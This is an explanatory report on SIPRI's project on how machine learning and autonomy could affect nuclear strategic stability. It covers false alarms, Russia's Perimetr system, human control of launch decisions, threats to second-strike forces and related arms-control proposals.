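# SIPRI's Project on Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk

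## What SIPRI studied and how

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute in Sweden that has studied armed conflict, armaments and disarmament since 1966. Between 2018 and 2020, its project "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability" examined how recent advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might affect relations among nuclear-armed states, and whether those advances could make nuclear use more likely. The project ended in June 2020 with a synthesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020; hereafter "the 2020 report"). The researchers concluded that AI could stabilize some nuclear rivalries and destabilize others, and they found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war. They thought political tension, poor communication and misread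 signals would matter at least as much.

### The project and its publications

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for the project. Its *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security* lists $400,000 for SIPRI, one of eight awards chosen from 50 proposals. The foundation says the grant dates from September 2017 and ran for 30 months. Vincent Boulanin, who worked on emerging technologies at SIPRI, led the project with Lora Saalman, then head of the institute's China programme. Petr Topychkanov, a specialist in nuclear arms control, and Fei Su joined them.

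The project developed most of its ideas at four two-day workshops. In May 2018 SIPRI hosted more than 35 academics, officials, military experts and engineers in Stockholm to discuss Europe and North America. In September SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations brought a similar number to Beijing, where small groups built crisis scenarios for places such as the South China Sea and the Korean peninsula. In February 2019 SIPRI and the Sri Lankan Pathfinder Foundation held a workshop on South Asia in Colombo. The last workshop, which SIPRI and the EastWest Institute held in New York that May for just over 25 people, considered the regions together. Much of its agenda concerned confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as sharing information, that reduce mistrust between states.

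Each regional workshop led to a volume of essays titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, with 14 contributors, Saalman (2019) the East Asian one, with 13, and Topychkanov (2020) the South Asian one, with eight. The contributors, who ranged from a computer scientist in Dortmund to United Nations disarmament officials, wrote under their own names and expressed their own views.

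The 2020 report drew on all this to answer four questions:

1. What can AI do, and what could nuclear-armed states get out of it?
2. Why and how heavily are those states investing in it, and do they have concrete plans for AI in their nuclear forces?
3. How might military AI affect strategic stability and nuclear risk, and how does the answer vary by region?
4. How could states reduce or prevent the risks?

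According to Saalman, one of the project's two questions was whether machine learning and autonomy would become the focus of an arms race. By 2020 the team preferred the term "capability race", because AI is a component of many systems and inspectors cannot count it as they count warheads.

### Strategic stability and the second strike

Strategic stability is a cold-war term that has acquired several meanings. The broadest covers any order in which states live together peacefully. Boulanin and colleagues chose the narrowest, in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms race stability). Both conditions depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

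An example with invented numbers shows why. Two hostile states, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles, and neither would accept the loss of ten cities for any victory. If B attacks first, it can find and destroy 80 of A's missiles, but A then fires the remaining 20 and B loses far more than it gained. B therefore has no reason to attack. A can also wait in a crisis, even when its warning systems signal an attack, because it could still retaliate afterward.

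If better sensors allowed B to destroy 98 of A's 100 missiles, two would survive. A knows that B might accept the risk of retaliation from those two in a desperate moment, so A has a reason to fire early, before its missiles are destroyed, and crisis stability is lost. Arms race stability is also lost, because A has a reason to build more missiles. At a loss rate of 98 per cent, it would need 1,000 to count on 20 surviving.

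All of this can happen even if B does not have the sensors, as long as A believes B has them or soon will. Boulanin and colleagues stress this point because AI is software, and outsiders cannot observe a program's abilities the way they can photograph a missile silo. They conclude that a rival's spending on AI, even outside the nuclear field, could frighten a state into destabilising steps years before any new weapon exists.

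SIPRI's emphasis on what states believe comes from Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, who defined strategic stability as a condition in which countries are confident that no adversary can undermine their deterrent. SIPRI took the wording from his 2012 essay "The myth of strategic stability". Podvig (2019) later spoke at the New York workshop on *Nuclear command and control and AI*. Doubts about the concept also surfaced within the project. Topychkanov notes that scholars dispute whether a cold-war idea fits India and Pakistan. He thinks it may, so long as it means only that leaders on both sides see no reason to strike first and do not expect the other side to do so. He seems to find the wider modern meanings of little use there, which is a fair argument for the narrow definition.

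### Three ways to escalate

Boulanin and colleagues define nuclear risk as the likelihood that a state uses a nuclear weapon. They group the ways this could happen into accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation, using definitions from a 2018 study of armed drones by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

Escalation is accidental when an unplanned action, such as a technical failure, takes a conflict across a recognised threshold. For example, an unmanned boat's guidance could fail, causing it to ram a foreign warship. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that its adversary will see a threshold crossed. It might bomb a radar to protect its own aircraft, unaware that the enemy relied on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold, as when a state losing a conventional war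 fires a nuclear weapon.

Real cases are harder to classify. If a commander orders a launch because a computer has wrongly reported incoming missiles, a technical fault leads to an intentional order. Boulanin and colleagues classify this case, a modern version of the Soviet false alarm of 1983, as accidental escalation. The label is therefore based on how the crisis began and gives little information about the commander's reasoning.

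### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

The project concentrated on two technologies, machine learning and autonomy. Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program is fitted to data and finds statistical relationships in it, so engineers do not have to write every rule by hand. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human intervention. Boulanin and colleagues treat it as a complex form of automation.

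A sonar alarm that rings whenever a sound passes a fixed loudness is only automated. Sonar software trained on thousands of recordings of submarines and whales uses machine learning, though a sailor may still decide what to do next. An underwater vehicle that patrols a strait for weeks and picks its own route is autonomous, and in principle engineers could have written all of its rules by hand. In practice, machine learning has made such vehicles far more capable, so the SIPRI team studied machine learning and autonomy together.

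Experts do not agree on where automation ends and autonomy begins. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sharply distinguishes automated systems, whose rules permit no deviation, from autonomous ones, which choose among courses of action. The engineer and historian David Mindell sees only a difference of degree. Boulanin and colleagues admit that in practice it is hard to categorize a given system.

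They are more definite about the weaknesses of machine learning. A program's performance depends on the quality of its training data. Its designers can observe its inputs and outputs but struggle to explain how it gets from one to the other, so it may fail in ways they did not foresee. Researchers had already shown that imperceptible changes to a picture could make image-recognition software mistake a lion for a car. In 2020 engineers had no reliable method for verifying that such a system was safe, and much of SIPRI's concern about nuclear uses stems from this.

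### The regional hypothesis

SIPRI's central hypothesis was that the effect of military AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk would vary by region. Boulanin and colleagues expected the effect to depend on the size and sophistication of conventional and nuclear arsenals, how quickly states adopt the technology, geographic and political tensions, whether rivals are technological equals, and how mature their strategic relationship is.

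In the example of two imaginary states, A and B, AI could either reduce or increase stability. If B is already stronger and uses AI to extend its lead, fewer of A's missiles would survive an attack, reducing stability. If A, the weaker side, uses AI to protect or hide its missiles, more of them would survive and the rivalry would become more stable. If the two start as equals, AI might even reduce tension by giving both governments better information in a crisis. A third nuclear power, C, complicates each case because a force that A builds against B may also alarm C.

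The hypothesis is sensible, but the project could do little to test it. Boulanin writes that it underlay the design of the workshops, and a project that sorts its discussions by region will tend to find regional differences. As stated, the hypothesis includes no weights for the factors and no result that would count against it. The regions also overlap. Experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States attended all four workshops, and Topychkanov reports that Indian authors object to the label "South Asia" in nuclear matters because it leaves out China, the threat that concerns them most.

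The volumes contain some evidence that experts' views of the technology differ by region. Saalman found that East Asian experts were drawn to the idea that machines could avoid human error by using objective criteria to make decisions. The Euro-Atlantic contributors, whatever their country, worried more that armed forces would overlook how brittle the machines are.

### What the method could and could not establish

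The project drew its evidence from public documents and expert discussion. The 2020 report tabulates each nuclear-armed state's known uses of AI in early warning, command and control, weapon delivery and other areas, and many of the cells are empty. When the report was published, Boulanin acknowledged in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk* that people outside government could only speculate about when and how AI would enter nuclear forces, because the nuclear-armed states had not been open about it.

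The public record was especially thin for North Korea. Boulanin and colleagues had to infer military interest from university papers, including a 2018 article from Kim Il Sung University on detecting network intrusions with neural networks, reasoning that the state tightly controls all advanced research. They found no public evidence that North Korea had applied machine learning or autonomy to its nuclear weapons. Workshop participants nevertheless repeatedly named it as a country that might adopt AI too early. North Korea does not appear in SIPRI's lists of the countries represented at the four meetings.

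The team did not estimate probabilities. It described scenarios as "unlikely", "plausible" or "not hard to imagine", and a reader cannot tell whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Little evidence would have supported precise figures, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But rough ranges from each participant would have shown where the experts disagreed and by how much, and later researchers could have compared those ranges with events.

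The 2020 report leaves most workshop participants unnamed. It refers to "one Russian expert" or to "some" people who disagreed, without specifying how many they were or what they specialised in. Anonymity may have encouraged candour, and the signed essays in the three volumes partly make up for the missing names. But anonymity could not remove all reluctance to speak. Topychkanov observes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid writing about nuclear use or safety failures in their own countries, because doing so may seem to expose vulnerabilities.

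When SIPRI announced the grant, it planned to cover nine nuclear-armed states, but the 2020 report covers eight, leaving out Israel. SIPRI explains in a footnote that Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and so is not a declared nuclear-armed state. That diplomatic distinction has no bearing on how AI might affect a nuclear force. SIPRI includes Israel among the nine in its 2026 yearbook, as defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026) reports, and people from Israel attended the Stockholm workshop. The omission removed the Middle East from the regional comparison, although SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, named the region in his preface as a place of growing nuclear rivalry.

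### The narrow-AI premise

The 2020 report covers only narrow AI, meaning software that performs one kind of task, such as recognising objects or translating text, and works reliably only under the conditions its makers intended. Boulanin and colleagues excluded artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed a human's ability to make sense of the world. They wrote that even the most optimistic researchers admitted it would remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. The footnote to that sentence, however, cites an article about Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, by 2045. A year earlier, Boulanin had similarly argued that policymakers should worry about armed forces misjudging the limits of existing software, not about superintelligent machines that resist control.

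By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long projects as an agent that chooses its own steps. The 2020 report assumed a separate, brittle program for each of these tasks.

The study's warnings about opaque and unpredictable software still apply to newer models, since engineers cannot fully explain how these reach their answers. But its focus on single-purpose tools left a gap, because SIPRI had little reason to consider the effects of a general model that could advise a leader on every aspect of a crisis at once, or pursue a plan of its own for hours.

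In September 2024 the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded a new 24-month SIPRI project on how AI in conventional forces might create pressure to escalate to nuclear war. The project's first paper (SIPRI, 2025) covered decision-support systems, which help commanders judge a situation and choose a response, and autonomous systems that could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. In September 2025 SIPRI tried out three escalation scenarios in Stockholm with diplomats and experts from countries including seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI also produced an essay and a public webinar that year on what AI agents mean for peace and security (SIPRI, 2025).

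## Early warning and the automation of launch decisions

During the cold war the Soviet Union and the United States both adopted launch-on-warning postures, which allowed their leaders to order a nuclear strike as soon as satellites and radars reported incoming missiles. A false alarm could therefore have led to a nuclear strike, and the warning systems on both sides produced many false alarms.

### Three false alarms

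On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts wrongly showed a massive Soviet strike under way. The missile force received a preliminary warning, and all the interceptor aircraft defending North America went on alert. Senior officers from the three posts conferred and checked the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. The error occurred because a simulated attack from a training tape had run on the live warning display.

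In Boulanin's Euro-Atlantic volume, the disarmament researcher John Borrie describes the next alarm. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, commanders at the North American Aerospace Defense Command telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming Soviet missiles. A few minutes later they raised the number to 2,200. Carter would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski was preparing to tell him when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Boulanin and colleagues add that the number of missiles on the displays kept changing, and that the raw data again showed no attack. Technicians traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

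Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, and his team could not tell whether the report was true. Petrov knew the system's technical limits and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken reflections off clouds for missile exhaust.

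Petrov later became famous as the man who had saved the world from nuclear war, but Topychkanov's chapter in the Euro-Atlantic volume describes a more limited role. Petrov's job was to interpret the display and report to his commanders, and he had no authority over a launch. Oko was one of several sources of warning, and it later emerged that the others did not support the alert. Topychkanov still thinks the risk of a mistaken order was high, because a real alert would have left operators almost no time for separate checks.

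Boulanin and colleagues conclude from the Petrov case that humans should stay "in the loop", meaning that a person must assess any warning and approve any launch. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are at least as strong an argument for good sensors, because officers could compare the display with separate data, whereas Petrov had to guess at American motives. No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. Scepticism has therefore always been correct so far, and nobody knows how a sceptical officer would handle a true warning.

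### Perimetr

Soviet leaders had a further fear, that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. In 1974 their government began work on Perimetr, a highly automated command system that entered service in 1985. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. Boulanin and colleagues set out its logic as a conditional rule:

- IF someone had switched the system on,
- AND a nuclear weapon had struck Soviet territory,
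- AND the link to the General Staff's war room was dead,
- THEN the system would start the process of retaliation.

Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors could supply the evidence of a nuclear explosion. The rule does not involve machine learning, and Borrie likens the system to an automated telephone exchange.

Accounts differ on who held the final decision. According to Borrie, retaliation required a person to act, because authority passed to a few duty officers deep in a bunker, who could then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to silos, submarines and bombers. According to Topychkanov, Perimetr sends a request for a yes or no to the General Staff, then to the nuclear briefcase, then to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and it starts retaliation only if nobody replies. Authorised commanders can cancel the process at any stage, but it continues without them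 if they are all dead or cut off. Topychkanov also notes a third view, from a reference book that Podvig edited, that the rockets went into operation but the full system never did.

Even in Borrie's version, the humans may have little real control. He quotes the journalist David Hoffman's suggestion that officers who had repeatedly drilled the same checklist would simply follow it. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, made a similar argument about American missile crews.

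The Soviet case for Perimetr was that it would reduce the pressure to launch early. Leaders who trusted it could switch it on and wait when they were unsure of a warning, because retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. This is a serious argument that automation can in principle give leaders more time to decide. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not make the United States more cautious. American engineers built similar signal rockets but never connected them to an automatic rule, for fear of an accident.

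Russia froze Perimetr in 1995, and in 2011 the commander of its rocket forces confirmed that it was working again. Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had upgraded it. He thought it would be ineffective if the United States again placed intermediate-range missiles in Europe, because a first strike would leave too few Russian weapons for Perimetr to launch.

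### What machine learning could add

SIPRI saw the most potential for machine learning in early warning. Sensors that process their own data would improve detection, as with a surveillance drone that recognises an unusual movement of troops or weapons. Software could also find correlations across large, mixed collections of intelligence and use them to predict an adversary's nuclear activities, including preparations for an attack. Boulanin and colleagues thought these uses could give commanders a clearer picture and perhaps more time to decide.

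Page Stoutland, who wrote the Euro-Atlantic volume's chapter on American forces, adds that better radar processing could distinguish threats more accurately and so make a mistaken launch less likely. He also asks whether officials would be comfortable acting on a system's results when nobody can explain in simple terms how it reached them. An improved detector might produce fewer false alarms than Oko did, but its operators might be less able to recognise a false alarm when one occurred.

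SIPRI expected little change in command and control in the near term, because these systems already relied heavily on automation and conventional rule-based software would be enough to automate them further. It also considered machine learning too opaque and unpredictable for such a dangerous use. The field is conservative about technology, and American forces reportedly used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations until 2019. Boulanin and colleagues expected machine learning to help in supporting roles, such as protecting networks from cyberattack, while long-endurance drones might relay orders if satellites failed.

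In an August 2019 article, "America needs a 'Dead Hand'", the American experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called on the United States to develop fully automated nuclear command and control using machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues consider the article a notable exception to nuclear-weapon experts' general agreement against such automation. But a state that doubts its leaders would survive the first minutes of a war has the same reason to want such a system as the Soviet Union had, and better software does not remove that reason. Stoutland suspects that states with less secure forces may see an advantage in automating more.

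SIPRI's forecast has held up fairly well in public sources. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a later SIPRI study, reports that numerous nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning. It also quotes the head of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, who said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said this was because the forces had not yet fully studied the AI they were introducing even for some routine work, so his statement does not rule out automating the decision later.

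### A new Petrov incident

Participants at the Stockholm and New York workshops paid particular attention to a modern version of the 1983 false alarm, in which an early-warning system that uses machine learning wrongly identifies an attack and the military command has minutes to decide whether to launch. People still make the decision in this scenario, so the danger lies in how they reach it.

Armed forces adopt automation to gather information faster, but when their rivals do the same, the pace of warfare rises. Commanders then have less time and need more automation to keep up. Boulanin and colleagues call this a paradox, and it weakens their own hope that machine learning will give leaders longer to think.

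Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes the shortage of time more dangerous. Some workshop participants argued that operators would see less need to check a system with a better detection record than its predecessors, because it would seem safer. Petrov distrusted Oko partly because he knew its faults. Borrie doubts that people who have grown up with reliable smartphones and virtual assistants will be as sceptical of a warning screen.

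Operators can also trust a system too little, ignoring relevant information or overriding the machine on mistaken assumptions. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that carried the automated Aegis air-defence system and shot down a commercial airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. A general order to be more sceptical would therefore be a poor remedy, since it would reduce errors caused by too much trust but increase those caused by too little. Operators need to trust a system about as much as it deserves, but nobody can measure how much trust a warning system deserves if it has never faced a real attack.

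Even a well-calibrated operator may respond to a problem too late. When automation does nearly all the work, the person supervising it can lose track of the situation and then fail to regain control in an emergency. SIPRI's example is the American Patriot missile system, which was under human supervision when it was involved in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human control gives little protection if operators lack training or if their displays do not show what is happening. In a nuclear alert, operators might also have to work out whether a fault or enemy interference had caused the warning.

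### Redundancy and shared causes

One Russian expert thought the workshops were overstating the danger. "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", he said, and states with nuclear weapons on alert have learned to deal with them. They would not authorise a launch based on information from a single system or type of system, and would cross-check it against others. If they used machine learning, they would probably combine warning systems with different algorithms and training data.

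The American alarms support him, since cross-checking exposed the errors in both. But the protection depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not SIPRI's, that two warning systems each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm together about once in a million checks. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both systems, this will happen about once in 10,000 checks. At one check a minute, that is about once a week instead of once in two years. Adding a third independent system would cut the rate to one in a billion, but it would not help against a fault common to all three.

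Causes of error shared by separate warning channels are easy to find. In 1979 a single simulation displayed the same imaginary attack at three command posts, so an officer who checked only by telephoning the other two would have heard his error confirmed. Machine learning could create shared causes that are harder to see. Engineers have data from many missile tests but none from a large nuclear attack, so they would have to simulate one, and separate teams could build the same wrong assumptions into their simulations. A state that used one general-purpose model to analyse radar data, summarise intelligence and brief the commander would have the same weakness in all three channels. Redundancy also adds complexity, which Borrie notes can itself cause failures.

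Other participants replied that poorer or insecure states, such as North Korea, might lack the money or the will to meet the Russian expert's standard. Borrie's history supports the point about cost, since even the Soviet Union did not always have independent sensors to compare.

In 2020 this objection was still partly hypothetical. According to Boulanin and colleagues, North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly lacked early-warning systems or operationally deployed nuclear weapons, so a Petrov incident there seemed unlikely outside a deep crisis or war. This is less reassuring now, because Su and colleagues report that India has been negotiating with Russia to buy long-range warning radars, and that some analysts believe it is building an ability to launch on warning. The United States has claimed that China may be moving in the same direction. From the day they acquire such systems, states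 will need the redundancy the Russian expert described.

### Safeguards and a proposed ban

Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is the launch of weapons after a decision, and the bar between them is human assessment and decision. Both weights are already highly automated. He warns that they must be kept separate, because hidden interactions between warning and launch systems could turn a small fault into a catastrophe. He also worries that the human role could shrink without any deliberate choice, as software takes over more of the assessment.

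SIPRI's main safeguards would keep the bar in place:

- Engineers should separate warning systems from launch systems, with people as the only link between them.
- Warning should come from different types of sensor and from algorithms trained on different data, so that each can check the others.
- Trained analysts should verify what the systems report, using human intelligence as well, and only people should authorise a launch.
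- Armed forces should test each system for its limits as well as its abilities, and run trials that measure how well operators understand the situation.
- States should keep machine learning out of nuclear command and control until they have reliable ways to test it.

These measures are sensible, and a state can adopt most of them on its own. But analysts' verification is worth little if the posture allows only a few minutes for it. Taking missiles off launch-on-warning status would help more, because leaders could wait for better evidence. Boulanin and colleagues favour this for Russia and the United States, although they considered it unrealistic in 2020.

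Another option raised was a ban under international law on fully automated nuclear command and control. Workshop participants generally thought a new arms control instrument premature, but all were uncomfortable with this use of AI. They considered it morally wrong and likely to increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear war. A narrow ban would be easier for states to accept because it would leave them free to use AI elsewhere in their forces.

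The agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to read a command system's code to confirm that it has no automatic mode, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. Even if one did, it could install different code after they left. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the agreement might do without a verification protocol, as the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention does. It would then express a shared norm, but a state that suspected a rival of cheating would have no way to check.

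A ban would also not prevent the new Petrov incident, because in that scenario a human gives the order. Alice Saltini, of the European Leadership Network, has proposed a broader moratorium. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would suspend the use of high-risk AI models throughout nuclear command, control and communications until they agree on how to assess the risks. This could cover software that only advises a commander, but it would be at least as hard to verify as SIPRI's ban, and states would have to give up more.

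### What states have agreed and refused

Governments have found it fairly easy to endorse human control in general terms. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2022. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit on military AI that year, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed a document that included a commitment to human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. None of these commitments included a way to check compliance.

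On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

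The American vote does not prove that Washington wants to automate launches. Its delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step towards global governance of the technology. The nuclear resolution also covers whole command systems, while the statement with China concerned only the decision to use a weapon. Still, the nuclear-weapon states would not support the resolution even though General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding. Talks on autonomous weapons outside the nuclear field have made little more progress. In November 2026, opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a weakened agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

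Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned the principle of human control when the United States sought support for its 2023 declaration on military AI. The officials feared that insisting on a human decision to use nuclear weapons might make such a decision seem legitimate. The updated text omitted the principle.

Su and colleagues' main finding is that states have no agreed definition of "human control". Some may mean a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, while others may mean a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can stop it. The two accounts of Perimetr illustrate the difference. In Borrie's account, a human is in the loop because officers must fire the rockets. Topychkanov describes a system that can launch without humans, though they can intervene, and he still regards it as keeping a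 human in the loop. Russia could therefore promise human control and keep either version of the system.

States have also not specified which actions besides the launch order must remain under human control. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI that they find destabilising in particular functions, such as warning and decision support. They also suggest a UN study to collect governments' views, and safety standards that each state could apply to its own classified systems. Unlike a treaty, these standards would not require states to show their code to rivals.

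## Threats to second-strike forces, region by region

Leaders who know that some of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack do not have to act on a warning they doubt. To make sure some survive, states put missiles in hardened silos, move them around on trucks or hide them at sea. Better sensors and more accurate weapons could undo each of these protections, and SIPRI expected AI to improve both. The threat to each state would depend on where it kept its weapons and who was looking for them.

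### The hunt for missile submarines

Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines are harder to destroy in a surprise attack than any other launch platform. They patrol an immense area and sensors work poorly under water, so an enemy does not know where to strike. Some analysts believe these submarines made the cold war more stable.

In Boulanin's Euro-Atlantic volume, the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli questions the "sacrosanct assumption" that nuclear-armed submarines are immune to a pre-emptive strike. He worries that autonomous boats and underwater vehicles could detect, follow and perhaps attack them. Such vehicles could stay at sea for months, and they might be cheap enough to deploy in very large numbers, as the technology writer David Hambling argued in a 2016 briefing for British parliamentarians. The United States had already built Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship designed to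 find and trail submarines by itself.

AI could also improve the sensors. Maaike Verbruggen, a doctoral researcher in Brussels who wrote for Topychkanov's South Asian volume, expects gains in low-frequency sonar, in the analysis of background noise and in methods that use reflected laser light instead of sound. But she also expects AI to help crews with navigation, control and underwater detection on the new classes of submarine that France, the United Kingdom and the United States are each developing.

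Naval specialists regarded the scenario with "extreme scepticism", according to a 2016 *RUSI Journal* article by J. Gates that Boulanin and colleagues rely on. Water weakens and distorts the signals that would reveal a submarine. It is also hard to make a small vehicle's sensors effective and to put them where they would be useful.

The number of vehicles needed to search a submarine patrol area depends heavily on the range of their sensors. To illustrate with invented figures, covering 10 million square kilometres would take more than 30,000 vehicles if each could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, and more than three million if the range were one kilometre. Better software can extend the range by picking a faint signal out of noise, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

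A strait is much easier to watch. With a detection range of 10 kilometres, three vehicles could cover a passage 50 kilometres wide, and even with a range of one kilometre, 25 would be enough. Boulanin and colleagues therefore take more seriously the possibility that autonomous vehicles will monitor the chokepoints submarines pass through on their way to and from patrol. The vehicles would form a virtual barrier, raising an alarm when a submarine came through. They might then follow it, though this is harder because crews train to evade pursuers.

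The risk that an enemy could find missile submarines on patrol is mainly a problem for China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few of them and must send them along predictable routes. If an enemy has an 80 per cent chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, its chance of finding all those on patrol is 80 per cent when a state has one at sea and about 33 per cent when it has five. Russia and the United States have larger fleets, though far smaller than in the cold war. Verbruggen adds that Russia keeps a significant part of its fleet in the Arctic, where unmanned sensors could start to monitor traffic that was previously hard to observe.

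Chinese experts were notably interested in the subject, partly because China's submarines were already vulnerable and partly because China could use the same sensors against foreign vessels.

Gates's doubts about sensors deserve less weight now than his doubts about the ocean, because the software that interprets underwater sound has improved greatly since 2016, while the physics of sound in water is the same. Analysts still fear for the survival of second-strike forces. Manpreet Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, describes four ways in which military AI could upset deterrence and begins with this fear. But to destroy a second-strike force at sea, an attacker would have to find nearly every submarine on patrol and track them all until the moment of attack, and chokepoint sensors alone would not achieve that.

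### Conventional strikes and missile defence

Land-based forces may be easier to find. Verbruggen describes software that searches satellite images for mobile launchers in transit, and cites a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme to use AI to find hidden nuclear missiles. Once an attacker has located a launcher, precise guidance could let a conventional warhead destroy a target that previously required a nuclear one.

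Boulanin and colleagues, drawing on work by Frank Sauer and Cai Cuihong among others, add several conventional threats. Stealthy unmanned aircraft and hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, could penetrate air defences and hit nuclear forces. Cyberattacks could disable a missile or its command system before launch. Chinese and Russian experts were especially concerned about this overlap of conventional and nuclear war. They thought a fast, precise conventional attack on a country's command system could be as destabilising as a nuclear threat.

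The range of possible attackers has since widened. Su and colleagues argue that AI gives technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, new tools to disrupt or neutralise an adversary's forces. They also report that nuclear-armed states have begun to address advanced conventional threats in their nuclear doctrines.

After a first strike, the attacker would use missile defence against whatever the victim could still launch. In the earlier example, B destroys 80 of A's 100 missiles and A fires the remaining 20. A defence that can stop 15 missiles would make little difference against 100, but against 20 it would let through only five, too few to destroy the ten cities that B is unwilling to lose.

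SIPRI's contributors disagreed about how much AI would improve such defences. Air-defence systems have recognised targets automatically since the 1970s, but engineers had to supply them with samples of each target in every kind of weather and against every background. Boulanin and colleagues think that machine learning could greatly simplify this work, because software could learn to distinguish targets by itself and train on realistic synthetic data. Verbruggen expects only incremental progress and sees no sign that it will alter strategic relations. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian researcher, describes how AI could help the attacker by making decoys behave like real warheads and letting warheads change course at random. Since both sides can use the technology, Verbruggen's cautious forecast seems more likely to be right, at least for large arsenals.

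Better defences could also indirectly make nuclear use more likely. A state that no longer expects its conventional attacks to get through might turn to low-yield nuclear weapons on platforms that are harder to stop. Boulanin and colleagues see this kind of thinking behind the low-yield warheads the United States put on its submarine missiles in early 2020. The United States was responding to Russia's alleged willingness to use a nuclear weapon to end a conventional war, so AI was at most a background concern.

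### Poseidon and autonomous delivery

Russian television revealed in 2015 that Russia was developing Poseidon, a large nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that could carry a nuclear warhead. According to press reports, it can travel 10,000 kilometres, reach 56 knots and dive to 1,000 metres. It would operate autonomously, mainly because nobody can steer a vehicle remotely at such depths.

Ballistic missiles already operate autonomously after launch, flying to their targets without further instructions. Unmanned vehicles add endurance and, in some cases, the possibility of recall. Leaders could recall a drone bomber on patrol, which would give them more time to decide. Poseidon would also have endurance, taking about four days at full speed to cover its maximum range, but its commanders might have no reliable way to recall it.

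A weapon that slow is poorly suited to a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles. It makes more sense as a way to retaliate while avoiding American missile defences, so it could strengthen stability as SIPRI defines it. Boulanin and colleagues list unmanned submarines among the delivery systems that could increase a major power's confidence in its deterrent, but they also list autonomous delivery among the destabilising uses of AI. Both entries are defensible, because the vehicle could make Russia's ability to retaliate more secure but also make an accident more likely by carrying a nuclear warhead beyond direct human control.

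Stefanovich doubts that Poseidon is necessarily a nuclear weapon. He suggests that Russia might use it for surveillance or for laying mines precisely. If so, other states could not tell from the vehicle's appearance which mission it was on.

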